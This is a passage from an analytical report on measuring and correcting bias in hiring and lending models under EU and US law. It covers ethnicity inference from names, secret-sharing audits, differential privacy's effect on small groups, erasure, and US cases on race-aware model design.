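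Even where an employer could make the estimate, it would probably count as special category data. In *OT* (2022), which concerned a Lithuanian anti-corruption law requiring officials' declarations of interests to be published online, the Court of Justice held that the name of an official's partner can be special category data because readers can deduce the official's sexual orientation from it. In *Meta Platforms v Bundeskartellamt* (2023), which concerned data about people's visits to other companies' websites, the court added that the ban on processing such data applies whether or not the information revealed is correct, and whether or not the company was trying to obtain it.

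*Lindenapotheke* (2024) makes it hard to argue that an inference falls outside Article 9 because it is only probable. A German pharmacist sold pharmacy-only, non-prescription medicines on Amazon. The Court of Justice held that the orders were health data about the customers, even though they might have been buying for someone else, because it was enough that the medicines were probably for them.

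This cannot mean that every list of surnames is special category data, or every shop would need an Article 9 exception to keep a customer file. The ICO sensibly takes the view that simply holding names that suggest an ethnicity does not require an exception, but using them because they suggest it does. The Court of Justice has not ruled on surnames, but on the ICO's view an employer running BISG would need an exception, since the purpose of BISG is to estimate ethnicity.

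The employer would therefore need an exception, most likely Article 4a of the AI Act, which requires it to consider other data first. It is doubtful whether estimated ethnicity counts as other data, because it is probably special category data itself. The employer could instead compare shortlisting rates between postcodes with different ethnic compositions, without estimating anyone's ethnicity. Postcode data more clearly counts as other data, but the comparison would miss discrimination between people in the same postcode.

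Photographs and video interviews fall under a stricter rule. Article 5 of the AI Act, as reproduced by Osborne Clarke, prohibits systems that categorise people individually by their biometric data to infer their race, religious beliefs or sexual orientation, among other things. The ban makes no exception for bias testing. It exempts the labelling or filtering of lawfully acquired biometric datasets, so a developer who wants to balance a set of training photographs could probably sort them by skin colour. An employer that ran software over its applicants' faces to guess their race probably could not rely on that exemption. The ban does not mention sex or age, and it does not cover BISG, because names and addresses are not biometric data.

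### Counting answers that nobody can read

The other approach uses people's real answers about their protected attributes. Secure multi-party computation lets several parties compute a joint result without showing each other their data, and additive secret sharing is one of the simplest ways to do it.

Suppose an employer and an outside auditor want to compare shortlisting rates for five applicants. All arithmetic keeps only the last two digits, so 103 becomes 3 and −36 becomes 64. Each applicant's answer is 1 if they belong to the minority and 0 if they do not. The applicant's browser picks a random number from 0 to 99 and sends it to the employer. It sends the auditor whatever number must be added to get the answer:

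| Applicant | Answer | Employer's share | Auditor's share | Shortlisted (1 = yes) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 37 | 64 | 1 |
| 2 | 1 | 82 | 19 | 0 |
| 3 | 0 | 15 | 85 | 1 |
| 4 | 0 | 60 | 40 | 1 |
| 5 | 1 | 91 | 10 | 0 |
| Total | 3 | 85 | 18 | 3 |

A share reveals nothing by itself, because the employer was equally likely to receive 37 whether the first applicant's answer was 0 or 1. But the two parties' totals, 85 and 18, add up to 103, so they learn that three applicants belong to the minority.

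They also need to know how many of those three the employer shortlisted. The employer splits its decisions into shares in the same way, so that the auditor cannot see them either. For each applicant, the parties then have to multiply the answer m by the decision d, although neither knows both. The standard technique uses two random numbers, a and b, and their product c. These are prepared in advance and split into shares, so neither party knows them.

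The parties reveal only m − a and d − b, which look random because a and b are random. They can then compute shares of the product from the identity

m × d = c + (m − a) × b + (d − b) × a + (m − a) × (d − b)

For the first applicant, let a = 24 and b = 58, so c is 92, the last two digits of 1,392. The parties see 77 and 43. The right-hand side is 92 + 77 × 58 + 43 × 24 + 77 × 43 = 8,901, which ends in 01, so the product is 1. In practice, neither party sees this product, because each computes only its own share of it. Each party adds up its shares for all five applicants, and they combine their sums to reveal the total, which is also 1.

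The employer thus shortlisted one of three minority applicants and both other applicants. From this, it can work out that both people it rejected belong to the minority. Secret sharing protects the inputs but doesn't stop anyone from deducing information from the result, so a real audit should withhold results for small groups or add random noise to them.

*Productionized Fairness Measurement Under Privacy Constraints* (Osoba, He and colleagues, 2026) describes a related technique that LinkedIn uses. Only about 6% of its American members have told the company their race, so it combines their answers with BISG. One team holds the race probabilities, and the product team holds the scores and outcomes. The product team encrypts its figures so that the other team can multiply them by the probabilities and add them up without decrypting them. The product team then decrypts only the results for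 each group.

LinkedIn found no statistically significant disadvantage for any group in the two ranking systems it reported on. In one of the tests, however, every group's ranking quality was below 80% of the figure for the whole test population, which suggests that the sample was unrepresentative. The company had left out members in some states because of local privacy laws. Encryption also doesn't correct the errors in BISG.

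### A protocol for monitoring hiring tools

LinkedIn's two teams work for the same company, so outsiders have to trust it to keep them apart. He, Baranowska and colleagues (2026), in *Co-designing for Compliance*, developed a protocol that gives one of the two roles to an independent organisation. Computer scientists and lawyers designed it with InfoJobs, a job platform based in Spain. The main parties are:

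- **The provider** of the hiring model, which sets up the monitoring and corrects the model if necessary.
- **The deployer**, usually the employer, which holds the applications, scores and hiring decisions.
- **A trusted third party**, such as a research centre or a non-profit, which asks candidates for their protected attributes.
- **The candidates**, who may refuse to answer.

The platform sends each candidate to the third party's website with a code in place of a name. The third party splits the candidate's answer into two shares, sends one to the employer, keeps the other and deletes the original. If a candidate declines to answer, it splits a dummy value instead, so the employer cannot tell who answered. The employer and the third party then compute the group totals together.

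The legal basis is explicit consent, and candidates may feel freer to refuse an independent body than an employer. He and colleagues say that the third party should ask only after candidates learn the hiring result, to further reduce the pressure to consent. In their technical description, however, candidates go to the third party's website when they apply, which would weaken the argument for consent.

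They chose consent partly because the AI Act's original exception covered only testing before deployment, and they thought the draft amendment had the same limit. The final Article 4a also covers deployers, so an employer may now have an alternative to consent.

The team checked the software on invented hiring data with known biases, in pools of 10 to 10,000 candidates. The results differed from those of an ordinary calculation by about one part in a billion. InfoJobs then ran the system on 1,778,532 applications from 687,638 people for 8,429 jobs, which took about 46 minutes. A data scientist had spent about five months building the system, with help from colleagues. Most of that work went into combining data sources, preparing the figures and designing the dashboard, not into cryptography.

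These tests show that the computation is fast and accurate enough for regular monitoring, but they give little evidence of whether candidates would take part. InfoJobs acted as the third party itself and used only age and gender, which its users had already chosen to provide, so nobody had to decide whether to tell an outside organisation their ethnicity or religion. As with any optional questionnaire, uneven response rates could also distort the measured gap.

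The protocol also assumes that both parties follow the rules and do not pool their shares. Even then, candidates have to trust the third party, because it sees each answer before splitting it. If the candidate's browser split the answer instead, as in the five-applicant example, the third party would not see it.

### Are secret shares personal data?

Under *EDPS v SRB*, whether the shares are personal data depends on whether their holder can identify anyone from them, including by cross-checking with other information. Once the third party in the hiring protocol has deleted the answers, it holds only codes and random numbers. If it has kept no names, email addresses or internet addresses, those shares are probably not personal data in its hands. While it was collecting the answers, it was clearly processing special category data, at least if it asked about ethnicity.

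Unlike the recipient in *EDPS v SRB*, the employer knows who each candidate is, because the share is linked to an application, but it cannot read the ethnicity. The share is arguably still personal data, because it is a number in a named person's file. It is unlikely to be special category data unless the employer has a realistic way to get the other share, for instance because it owns the third party or can demand its records. No court seems to have decided this.

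The employer probably has duties under the GDPR even if the secret shares it holds are not personal data. In *Wirtschaftsakademie* (2018), a German education company ran a Facebook page and received only anonymous statistics about its visitors. The Court of Justice still held the company jointly responsible with Facebook for the processing behind those statistics, because the company had helped determine what Facebook collected and why. An employer that chooses which groups to compare and receives the selection rates is in a similar position. Secret sharing would reduce the risk to candidates and help the employer justify the audit, but the employer would still need a legal basis and would have to ensure that candidates know about the audit.

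### Trusted third parties and synthetic data

A trusted third party can also do the whole audit without cryptography. It collects readable answers, matches them with the employer's decisions and reports only the totals. Xin and colleagues cite British government work in favour of such intermediaries, and consider them more reliable in many cases than estimating race. Using an intermediary is simpler than secret sharing, and the auditor can investigate an unexpected result by looking at individual cases. But one organisation holds everyone's ethnicity and the decisions about them, so a single leak or dishonest employee could expose it all.

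Synthetic data are artificial records that imitate the patterns in real ones. They are useful for checking whether an audit tool counts correctly, as in the tests of the hiring protocol, but they cannot reveal an unknown disparity. If the employer has never recorded ethnicity, any link between ethnicity and qualifications in its synthetic applicants comes from an assumption or from someone else's data. To build them from real records, the employer first needs records that include ethnicity. Even then, generating a million synthetic applicants from the records of 400 real members of a minority adds no evidence about that minority beyond what the 400 records contain.

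Three of Article 4a's conditions distinguish these methods:

| Method | Does it count as trying other data first? | Privacy measures | Access by other parties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Estimating ethnicity from names and addresses | Probably not, because the estimates are special category data | The organisation has to add them | None needed |
| Trusted third party with readable answers | No | Depend on the third party | Yes, though it may be allowed if the third party is the organisation's contractor |
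| Secret sharing | No, because it starts from real answers | Very strong | Unclear, because each party holds only random numbers |
| Synthetic data | Yes, Article 4a mentions them | Little needed if the data are truly anonymous | Allowed if the data are truly anonymous |

Article 4a's ban on access by other parties does not apply if the third party collects the answers itself with valid consent, because consent is a separate exception. An employer that relies on Article 4a instead could argue that the random numbers it transfers are not special category data. That argument is reasonable, but a cautious employer would ask its data protection authority first.

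Synthetic data could help with a different problem, the ban on sending applicants' ethnicity to the vendor that built the model. If the employer lawfully collects the real data and builds a synthetic version that is truly anonymous, it can share that version with the vendor. But protecting a small minority's records well enough to make the data anonymous may blur the pattern that the vendor has to correct.

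## Does protecting privacy make decisions less accurate for small groups?

Exact audit results can expose individuals. The results for five applicants, for example, showed that both rejected people belonged to the minority. An auditor can prevent this by adding random noise to the results, but the same amount of noise distorts a small group's rate far more than a large group's. If developers add noise while training a model, the errors also affect its decisions.

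### Differential privacy and epsilon

Differential privacy is a mathematical limit on how much any one person's record can change an output. A randomised procedure M is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for any two datasets D and D′ that differ in one record, and for any set S of possible outputs,

Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ

A smaller epsilon (ε) means stronger privacy. Delta (δ) allows for a small probability of failure, and differential privacy is called "pure" when delta is zero. With pure differential privacy and an epsilon of 0.1, adding or removing your record changes the probability of any result by a factor of at most 1.11. Someone who was 50% sure that your record was in the data could become at most 52.5% sure after seeing the result.

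To publish a count, an auditor usually adds noise from the Laplace distribution, which is symmetrical around zero. One person can change a count by at most 1, so the noise needs a standard deviation of √2/ε, or about 14 when epsilon is 0.1. Suppose the auditor publishes how many people in each group an employer shortlisted, and the size of each group is already public:

| Epsilon | Most an observer at 50% could learn | Typical error in selection rate, group of 50 | Typical error, group of 5,000 |
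|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 52.5% sure | 28 points | 0.3 points |
| 1 | 73% sure | 2.8 points | 0.03 points |
| 5 | 99.3% sure | 0.6 points | 0.006 points |

If the employer shortlisted 20 of the 50, an epsilon of 0.1 gives about a 7% chance that the noise will push the published count below zero. But a rate of 40% among 50 people already has a standard error of about 7 percentage points, so the noise at an epsilon of 1 adds little uncertainty. In the earlier lending example, with 1,000 applicants in each group, even an epsilon of 0.1 would typically shift the 25-point gap by only about 2 points.

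Privacy losses add up, as *Fairness Under Composition* (2018) explains, so four audits of the same applicants, each with an epsilon of 0.1, have a combined epsilon of 0.4. Further calculations on a published result cause no further privacy loss, but they can introduce bias. For example, if a benefits agency replaces negative counts with zero, the counts for its smallest groups will be too high on average. *Decision Making with Differential Privacy under a Fairness Lens* (2021) cites research on census data that found privacy noise affected some groups disproportionately when the counts determined who received resources.

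### How private training can harm rare groups

A trained model can also reveal information about the people in its training data. The standard protection for neural networks is differentially private stochastic gradient descent (DP-SGD). Ordinary training adjusts a model's parameters a little at a time. Each record has a gradient, which gives the direction and size of the adjustment that the record calls for. DP-SGD limits and blurs these gradients:

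1. Draw a random batch of records and compute each record's gradient separately.
2. Clip every gradient that is longer than a fixed bound by shrinking it to that length.
3. Add up the clipped gradients and add random noise in proportion to the bound.
4. Adjust the model by the noisy average.
5. Repeat with new batches, keeping track of the total epsilon.

Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov (2019) showed in *Differential Privacy Has Disparate Impact on Model Accuracy* that differential privacy can reduce accuracy more for rare groups than for common ones. In one experiment, they trained a model to recognise handwritten digits but kept only 500 of the 5,851 images of the digit 8. Without differential privacy, the model recognised 97% of 8s and 99% of 2s. With DP-SGD and an epsilon of about 6, it recognised 77% of 8s and 98% of 2s.

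A batch of 256 images contained only two or three 8s. Early in ordinary training, their average gradient had a length of 12, while those of the other digits were below 3. Clipping gradients to a maximum length of 1 removes eleven-twelfths of a gradient of length 12 but only two-thirds of one of length 3. After clipping, the 8s in a batch could together contribute at most 2 or 3 units to the model's update, compared with about 28 for a common digit, and the noise was the same for both. Clipping alone or noise alone reduced accuracy on 8s only to 93%. Most of the accuracy loss came from combining them, because the noise could outweigh the few clipped gradients.

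Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov found the same pattern in more realistic tasks. They trained a model to classify faces by gender using 29,500 images of lighter-skinned people and 500 of darker-skinned people, and private training reduced accuracy more for the darker-skinned faces. It also reduced accuracy more for tweets in African-American English, which made up 1,000 of another model's 61,000 training examples. Rarity was not the only cause, since the private model in a test on plants and animals still recognised reptiles well even though they were relatively rare.

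### What later studies found

These experiments measured accuracy, which is not the same as who gets a loan. Demelius, Kowald and colleagues (2025), in *Private and Fair Machine Learning*, compared several measures on six datasets, including ones on income, bar exam results and rearrest. They set epsilon to 5 and, for the results below, used the training settings that gave the non-private model its best accuracy:

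| Gap between groups | Datasets on which private training significantly widened it |
|---|---|
| Accuracy | 4 of 6 |
| True or false positive rate (equalised odds) | 3 of 5 |
| Selection rate (demographic parity) | 2 of 5 |
| Predictive value (predictive parity) | 1 of 5 |

An organisation therefore cannot assume that private training will or won't widen the gap that matters legally. Demelius and colleagues found that choosing settings specifically for private training always improved overall accuracy but narrowed the accuracy gap on only three of the six datasets, whereas earlier research had suggested that it mostly removes the problem. Trying many settings on the same data also leaks more information about the people in it.

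Xu and Chen (2026), in *Differential Privacy in Two-Layer Networks*, offer a mathematical explanation for a simple kind of neural network. They derive an upper limit on the error that privacy noise adds for each group:

added error ≤ constant / (γ × Λ × F)

Here γ is the group's share of the data, Λ measures how much of its gradients remains after clipping, and F is the strength of its distinguishing features relative to the noise. Halving a group's share doubles the limit. But a large group can also lose accuracy if its gradients are long or its features are weak, so balancing group sizes may not prevent this.

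Developers can reduce the loss of accuracy by first training on public data, a step that needs no added noise. This works best when the public data resemble the private data. In one test, Xu and Chen took a model that had learned from ordinary photographs and trained it privately on similar ones. It reached 91% accuracy, but only 37% when they rotated the private images by 67.5 degrees. A lender that starts with a model trained mostly on data from majority-group customers might therefore improve accuracy less for its minority applicants.

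Another remedy is to change the clipping bound. Some methods adjust it during training, and *Mitigating Disparate Impact of Differentially Private Learning through Bounded Adaptive Clipping* (2025) adds a minimum so that the bound cannot become too small for minority records to influence the model. For synthetic data, disparities depend on the generator. *Disparate Impact in Synthetic Data Generation* (2026) found that modelling each group separately generally reduced disparities, but put the minority at a disadvantage when privacy was strong. Privacy had no visible effect on a simpler method called MST.

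Dropping privacy protection would also put small groups at risk, because their members are often the easiest to identify from a model. *Revisiting the Provable-Auditable Privacy Gap of DP-SGD* (2026) planted a record in a set of coloured digits and tested how well an attacker could detect it from the resulting model. The attack implied an epsilon of at least 1.145 when the record belonged to a minority, but only 0.043 when it belonged to a majority. Making a model fairer can increase this exposure. *Trustworthy AI Must Account for Interactions* (2025) points out that training methods that emphasise underrepresented groups can also make a model memorise their records more strongly.

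### Can a private model be exactly fair?

Equal opportunity requires equal true positive rates across groups. In *On the compatibility of privacy and fairness*, Cummings, Kimpara and colleagues (2019) concluded that a learning algorithm with pure differential privacy cannot both guarantee exact equal opportunity and be more accurate than a rule that gives everyone the same answer.

Agarwal, in *Trade-Offs between Fairness and Privacy in Machine Learning*, found a gap in the proof but proved a stronger result, which also covers approximate fairness and other measures such as demographic parity. The argument has four steps:

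1. Suppose the algorithm might produce a certain model from one population's data. Under pure differential privacy, it must also have some chance of producing that model from slightly different data, because e^ε times zero is still zero.
2. A chain of small changes connects any population to any other, so the algorithm might produce the same model from any population.
3. If the algorithm guarantees fairness, the model must therefore be fair for every possible population.
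4. Only a model that gives everyone the same answer can be. Suppose a model refuses low earners in group B and approves high earners in group A. It would be grossly unfair in a population where nearly all those low earners would repay and nearly all those high earners would default.

This holds for any finite epsilon, however large, so adding less noise does not remove the conflict. The conflict arises because the algorithm must always produce a fair model, even for populations that no lender will ever meet. Agarwal leaves open what happens if one considers only realistic populations or accepts a small chance of an unfair model. Cummings and colleagues give an efficient private algorithm that is approximately fair with high probability. *Differentially Private Fair Learning* (Jagielski, Kearns and colleagues, 2018) presents two algorithms that combine equalised odds with differential privacy,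 with delta above zero.

Pinzón, Palamidessi and colleagues (2021) proved in *On the impossibility of non-trivial accuracy under fairness constraints* that, even without privacy protections, exact equal opportunity rules out useful accuracy for some populations. The impossibility results are a good reason not to promise perfect fairness, but they are little help in judging whether a lender can keep a disparity small.

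### Data minimisation

The GDPR's data minimisation principle limits personal data to what is adequate, relevant and necessary for the purpose. Removing a feature can hurt one group more if the model relies on it more for that group. Suppose a lender's model classifies 85% of applicants with long credit histories correctly. For applicants without them, it gets 80% right if it knows their rent payments and 60% if it does not. If 90% of group A and 50% of group B have long histories, removing the rent data has this effect:

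| | Group A | Group B | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy with rent data | 84.5% | 82.5% | 2 points |
| Accuracy without rent data | 82.5% | 72.5% | 10 points |

Few experiments have directly measured how often this happens. *Data Minimization at Inference Time* (2023) presents a method that collects only the features needed to decide each person's case, but leaves its unequal effects for future research. A method like this could make people in one group reveal more than others to get an equally accurate decision. *Fair Inputs and Fair Outputs* (2020) describes this as a trade-off between fairness in privacy and fairness in accuracy.

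The evidence on using fewer records is clearer. When Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov varied the number of examples of the digit 8, accuracy on 8s depended on how many there were, even without privacy protection, and the effect became significant when only 50 were left. But *SoK* (2025), a review of minimisation methods, notes that carefully selecting which data to keep can often improve a model.

The law does not require the lender to delete rent data that it needs to assess applicants accurately. According to *The European Union general data protection regulation* (2025), the data minimisation principle prohibits collecting as much data as possible in case they become useful later. A test showing that the rent data reduce errors for group B would be good evidence that they are necessary. Deleting them might not protect applicants much anyway, since minimisation does not necessarily reduce privacy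 risks (*The Data Minimization Principle in Machine Learning*, 2024).

### Erasure

Article 17 of the GDPR lets people have their data erased in certain cases, for example when they withdraw consent and the organisation has no other legal basis for processing it. Deleting a record from a database does not remove its influence on a model already trained on it. The organisation can retrain the model without the record, or use "machine unlearning" methods that try to achieve the same result with less computation.

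The effect of erasure on fairness depends largely on who asks for it. *To Be Forgotten or To Be Fair* (2023) tested two unlearning methods on three datasets and found that evenly spread deletions hardly changed fairness. When deletions were uneven, the fairest method was SISA, which divides the training data among several smaller models so that only the affected ones need retraining. *Enabling Group Fairness in Graph Unlearning via Bi-level Debiasing* (2025) compared deletions by gender in German credit data. Deleting a given share of the disadvantaged group's records reduced accuracy more, and added more bias, than deleting the same share of the advantaged group's.

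If members of a minority trust a lender less and request erasure more often, the model may become less accurate for the members whose records remain. The lender cannot refuse a valid request for that reason, but it can check the model again after many deletions. *Fair Machine Unlearning* (2023) proposes a method that limits disparities while removing records.

Haruna (2026), in *Bias Redistribution in Visual Machine Unlearning*, made an image model forget young women as a group, and the model then tended to classify them as old women. Individual erasure requests would rarely have such a drastic effect.

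### When is a model anonymous?

No data protection authority in the EU, the UK or the United States appears to require a particular value of epsilon. The US Census Bureau chose a value of about 17 for the data on people in its 2020 redistricting files, but that choice applied only to its own statistics.

European authorities instead ask how likely it is that someone could obtain personal data from the model. In Opinion 28/2024, the EDPB (2024) set out how they should assess a developer's claim that a model is anonymous. According to Hunton's *EDPB Publishes Opinion on Processing of Personal Data*, the likelihood that someone could extract training data directly from the model must be insignificant, and so must the likelihood that its answers to queries would reveal such data, even by accident. PSC Europe's *Processing personal data in AI models* lists differential privacy among the measures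 authorities should consider, along with tests against known attacks and detailed records. The GDPR does not apply to a model that passes, but the board's secretariat warns in its slides that "the bar is high" (EDPB (2025)).

The EDPB's draft anonymisation guidelines of July 2026 come close to the idea behind differential privacy. An organisation can check whether an inference about John Smith depends on his data by comparing the results with and without his record. Differential privacy limits this difference, but a loose limit offers little assurance. At an epsilon of 5, his record could still change the probability of a result by a factor of up to 148. A developer who relies on a large epsilon would therefore need other evidence, such as failed attacks on the model.

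The draft also says that a dataset is anonymous only if the likelihood of identification is insignificant for everyone in it. Authorities seem likely to apply the same standard to models, in which case a model with a low average risk would not count as anonymous if an attacker could still identify members of a small minority. Developers should therefore test separately how well attacks work on small groups.

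### Does a privacy measure need justification?

If private training widens the gap in approval rates, it probably needs justification under European discrimination law like any other part of the model, though no court seems to have decided this. Protecting applicants' data is a legitimate aim, but the lender would also have to show that it could not protect the data equally well with a less harmful method. A claimant could point to alternatives such as a different way of clipping or more training data from the minority.

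The GDPR requires appropriate safeguards, taking account of cost and risk, but does not prescribe DP-SGD or its settings, so the lender could not simply answer that the regulation made it use the technique. The lender does have to comply with a valid erasure request, but it would still have to justify how it uses the resulting model. In an American employment case, the claimant could propose a version that protects privacy equally well with a smaller disparity.

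The closest British precedent is *Bridges*, where deleting data to protect privacy did not excuse the police's failure to check for bias. A public body that adopts private training should likewise check how this affects each group's results before relying on the model.

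## May a model use a protected attribute to reduce bias?

An organisation that finds an unjustified gap has to decide how to narrow it, and most technical remedies use the protected attribute in some way. The lender that approves 65% of group A and 40% of group B has four options:

- It can test its finished model by comparing decisions between the groups.
- It can use group membership during training, for example to penalise candidate models with unequal approval rates. The finished model then scores applicants without knowing their group.
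- It can set group-specific thresholds, so that someone in group B needs a lower score to get a loan than someone in group A.
- It can give the model each applicant's group as an input, alongside income and debts.

Using a protected attribute only to test a model doesn't change anyone's decision. If the model uses group-specific thresholds or takes the group as an input, two applicants who differ only in their group can get different decisions, which looks like direct discrimination. Most of the legal uncertainty is about using the attribute in training.

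### Why deleting the attribute is not enough

Deleting the protected attribute, a policy called fairness through unawareness, would avoid these questions, but it can leave the disparity in place. In *Does mitigating ML's impact disparity require treatment disparity?*, Lipton, Chouldechova and McAuley (2017) used data on 32,561 people to train a model that predicts who earns more than $50,000 a year, without giving it anyone's sex. In the data, about 31% of men and 11% of women earned that much. For people outside the training data, the model predicted a high income for 25% of men and 8% of women. The women's rate was 31% of the men's, slightly worse than the 36% in the data.

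The remaining variables still differed between men and women, and so did the recorded outcome that the model learned to predict.

Deleting a protected attribute can hurt the group the deletion is meant to protect. Women tend to reoffend less often than men with similar criminal records, so a risk score that ignores sex tends to overstate women's risk. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court let judges use COMPAS scores that took sex into account, because including sex made the scores more accurate. The defendant had argued that using sex violated due process, not that it denied him equal protection.

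### What happens when only training uses the attribute

Developers have tried to get around this by using the attribute in training and then hiding it from the finished model. Lipton and colleagues show the drawback with a constructed example of 2,000 job candidates. Past hiring depended only on work experience, of which men had 11 years on average and women five. Women also had longer hair, which was irrelevant to the job. A standard training method nearly equalised the hiring rates by rewarding long hair. It rejected several women with more than 12 years' experience because their hair was short, and accepted some less experienced men with long hair.

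The same thing happened with about 9,000 real applications to a master's programme. Men and women had almost equal admission rates, so the researchers added bias to the data by changing a quarter of the women's acceptances to rejections. The other variables predicted an applicant's sex only a little better than chance. Even so, the corrected model rejected 43 students whom an ordinary model would have admitted, including five women whose other characteristics resembled the men's.

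If the other variables completely reveal the protected attribute, hiding it from the model achieves nothing. Suppose a person's group z can be computed from their other data x, so that z = g(x). Any rule f(x, z) that uses the group then gives the same decisions as f(x, g(x)), which formally uses only x. Lipton and colleagues argue that the second rule should be just as legally suspect as the first.

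Group-specific thresholds avoid the hair-length problem and are the technically better remedy, but they are also the one that most openly treats people differently by group. To raise women's hiring rate with the least loss of accuracy, an employer should accept the rejected women who are most likely to do well, which means lowering the cut-off for women. This keeps candidates of each sex ranked by merit. Lipton and colleagues prove that, if the predicted probabilities are correct, no method that hides the attribute at the time of decision can be more accurate at the same selection rates. On the income data, the training method left the women's rate at 29% of the men's, while different thresholds raised it to 53% with the same overall accuracy. The training method did narrow the gap on three of the other four datasets.

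### *Ricci v. DeStefano* and the timing of a correction

American law clearly allows testing for bias, though lenders face limits on collecting the data. *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009) largely determines what an employer may do with the results. New Haven, Connecticut, gave promotion exams in its fire department. On the lieutenants' exam, 58% of white candidates passed, compared with 32% of Black candidates and 20% of Hispanic candidates. All ten people eligible for immediate promotion to lieutenant were white. The city threw out the results because it feared a disparate impact claim. Seventeen white firefighters and one Hispanic firefighter then sued.

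The Supreme Court ruled five to four for the firefighters. Discarding the results because of race was disparate treatment, and the city could justify it only with a "strong basis in evidence" that it would otherwise have been liable for disparate impact. The pass rates fell far below the four-fifths benchmark, but that was not enough, because the exams appeared job-related and the city could not identify an equally good alternative with a smaller disparity.

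However, the court said that an employer may consider, before giving a test, how to design it so that people of every race have a fair opportunity. An employer that compares several hiring models before using any of them seems to be doing that. An employer that scores 1,000 applicants, then rescores them with another model because it dislikes the racial makeup of the shortlist, is in a position much closer to New Haven's.

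Retraining a model for next year's applicants is a harder case. In *Accountable Algorithms* (2017), Kroll and colleagues read *Ricci* as a reason to build fairness in during design, because correcting an algorithm afterwards might be unlawful. Pauline Kim replied in *Auditing Algorithms for Discrimination* (2017) that *Ricci* does not stop an employer from auditing a model and changing it for future use. Kim's reading fits the facts better. The firefighters had studied for months for an exam and already had results, whereas next year's applicants have no claim to be scored by last year's model.

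The Office of Legal Counsel takes a much stricter view. It says even a neutral measure is intentional discrimination if its purpose is to alter the racial balance. On that view, an employer could break the law by choosing the model with the smallest racial gap, even before using it. The office cites, among other authorities, Justice Alito's dissent from the Supreme Court's 2024 refusal to hear a challenge to a Virginia high school's admissions policy. That refusal left in place a ruling in the school's favour.

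### The ban on adjusting scores by group

The US Civil Rights Act of 1991 forbids employers to adjust the scores of employment-related tests, use different thresholds or otherwise alter the results on the basis of race, colour, religion, sex or national origin. The Act ended a practice known as race-norming. In the 1980s, many state employment offices reported candidates' results on a federal aptitude test as percentiles within their own racial group, so the same answers earned a Black candidate a higher percentile than a white one. An employer cannot defend such an adjustment by showing that it makes the test more accurate.

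The act does not specify whether a model's score counts as a "test". A score based on applicants' answers to a questionnaire almost certainly does, while a score based only on CVs is slightly more open to argument. An employer would be unwise to rely on that argument, since applying different cut-offs by race would probably be ordinary disparate treatment even if the score were not a test.

Changing a model's weights may also be risky once results exist. In *Ricci*, the city's defenders suggested giving the oral exam more weight and the written exam less, which would have made some Black candidates eligible. The court said this could well have violated the ban on altering scores.

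There are two qualifications. In a 2001 case about Chicago firefighters, a federal appeals court held that employers may treat all scores within a band as equal because the band applies to everyone. In *Bauer v. Lynch* (2016), another appeals court said the FBI could require fewer push-ups of women than of men if the two standards demanded equal fitness. An employer might try to extend this reasoning to a score that means different things for men and women, but the court relied on physical differences between the sexes.

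### The Harvard ruling and race as an input

In *Students for Fair Admissions v. Harvard* (2023), the Supreme Court considered universities that counted an applicant's race as one factor among many, much as a model would if race were one of its inputs. The court held the practice unlawful, partly because the universities' goals were too vague to measure and their programmes had no clear end point. It also said that admissions are zero-sum, so a factor that helps some applicants counts against others. Applicants may still write about how race has affected their lives, provided the university judges them as individuals.

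The ruling applied the Constitution and Title VI, so it directly concerns public bodies and recipients of federal money. Private employers fall under Title VII. *United Steelworkers v. Weber* (1979) still lets them adopt limited affirmative action plans to correct a marked racial imbalance in traditionally segregated jobs. But Title VII's wording is very similar to Title VI's, as Justice Gorsuch pointed out in the Harvard case, and the Office of Legal Counsel already considers the EEOC's affirmative action regulations unlawful. An employer that relied on *Weber* to use race as an input to a hiring model would be taking a large risk.

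### Is race-aware design disparate treatment at all?

Before the Harvard ruling, three legal scholars argued, for different reasons, that the law allows some models to take account of race.

In *Is Algorithmic Affirmative Action Legal?* (2020), Jason Bent concluded that voluntarily building racial fairness constraints into an algorithm should survive both *Ricci* and the ban on adjusting scores. He also argued that at least some government uses could meet the Constitution's strict scrutiny test as remedies for past discrimination. The Harvard ruling has weakened this second argument, because the Supreme Court read the permitted remedies narrowly.

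In *Measuring Algorithmic Fairness* (2020), Deborah Hellman argues that using race to decide which other information a model should consider is not always disparate treatment. Suppose that frequent changes of address predict default among white borrowers but not among Black borrowers. A model without race as an input will penalise Black applicants for something irrelevant, whereas including race allows the model to disregard address changes for them. Hellman points out that the law already tolerates some racial classifications, such as those in police descriptions of suspects.

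However, a white applicant who has moved often would get a lower score than a Black applicant with the same file. *Manhart*, the pension case, counts against using group statistics this way, even when they are true. The model Hellman argues for may be more accurate, but a lender that used it would probably lose in court.

Kim objected in *Race-Aware Algorithms* (2022) to starting the analysis with affirmative action, because that assumes the developer has discriminated against white people and must justify it. A developer makes many choices about data, target and method, and no one is entitled to a particular version of the model as the correct one. Collecting more data on Black borrowers, or dropping a target that understates Black patients' illness, takes account of race without depriving white people of anything they had a right to. Only strategies that do discriminate would need a special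 justification.

Kim's argument holds up best after the Harvard ruling because it does not depend on an exception for affirmative action. It works well for better data and better targets, but is less convincing for the training method that rewarded long hair, which lowered some people's scores only because they resembled men.

### *xAI v. Weiser* and the claim that fairness duties compel discrimination

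The same dispute reached a federal court in Colorado in 2026. It concerned the state's AI act, since repealed, and the act's duty of reasonable care against algorithmic discrimination. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *xAI v. Weiser*, xAI sued Colorado's attorney general, Philip Weiser, on 9 April, and the federal government joined on xAI's side on 24 April.

The federal government's complaint makes two constitutional equal protection claims. One is that the act compels discrimination, much as the Office of Legal Counsel says Title VII does. The government argues that a company that monitors its results by group will inevitably find some disparity, and that fear of liability will push it to adjust its system until the disparity disappears, even if no court has found the disparity unlawful. According to the complaint, as quoted by the law firm Proskauer (2026), the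 act in effect requires companies to use race, sex and religion when they build and use models.

The other claim is that the Colorado act authorises discrimination. The act's definition of algorithmic discrimination excluded some uses of AI "to increase diversity or redress historical discrimination". The Justice Department (2026) objected that the act would hold companies responsible even for unintentional disparities while excusing some deliberate ones.

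The claim of compulsion does not distinguish between different uses of the attribute. Monitoring results by group does not treat anyone worse, and federal law itself requires mortgage lenders to report applicants' race. The act prohibited only unlawful disparities and required reasonable care, not equal results. A company could often narrow a gap by race-neutral means. An employer, for example, can replace a useless test.

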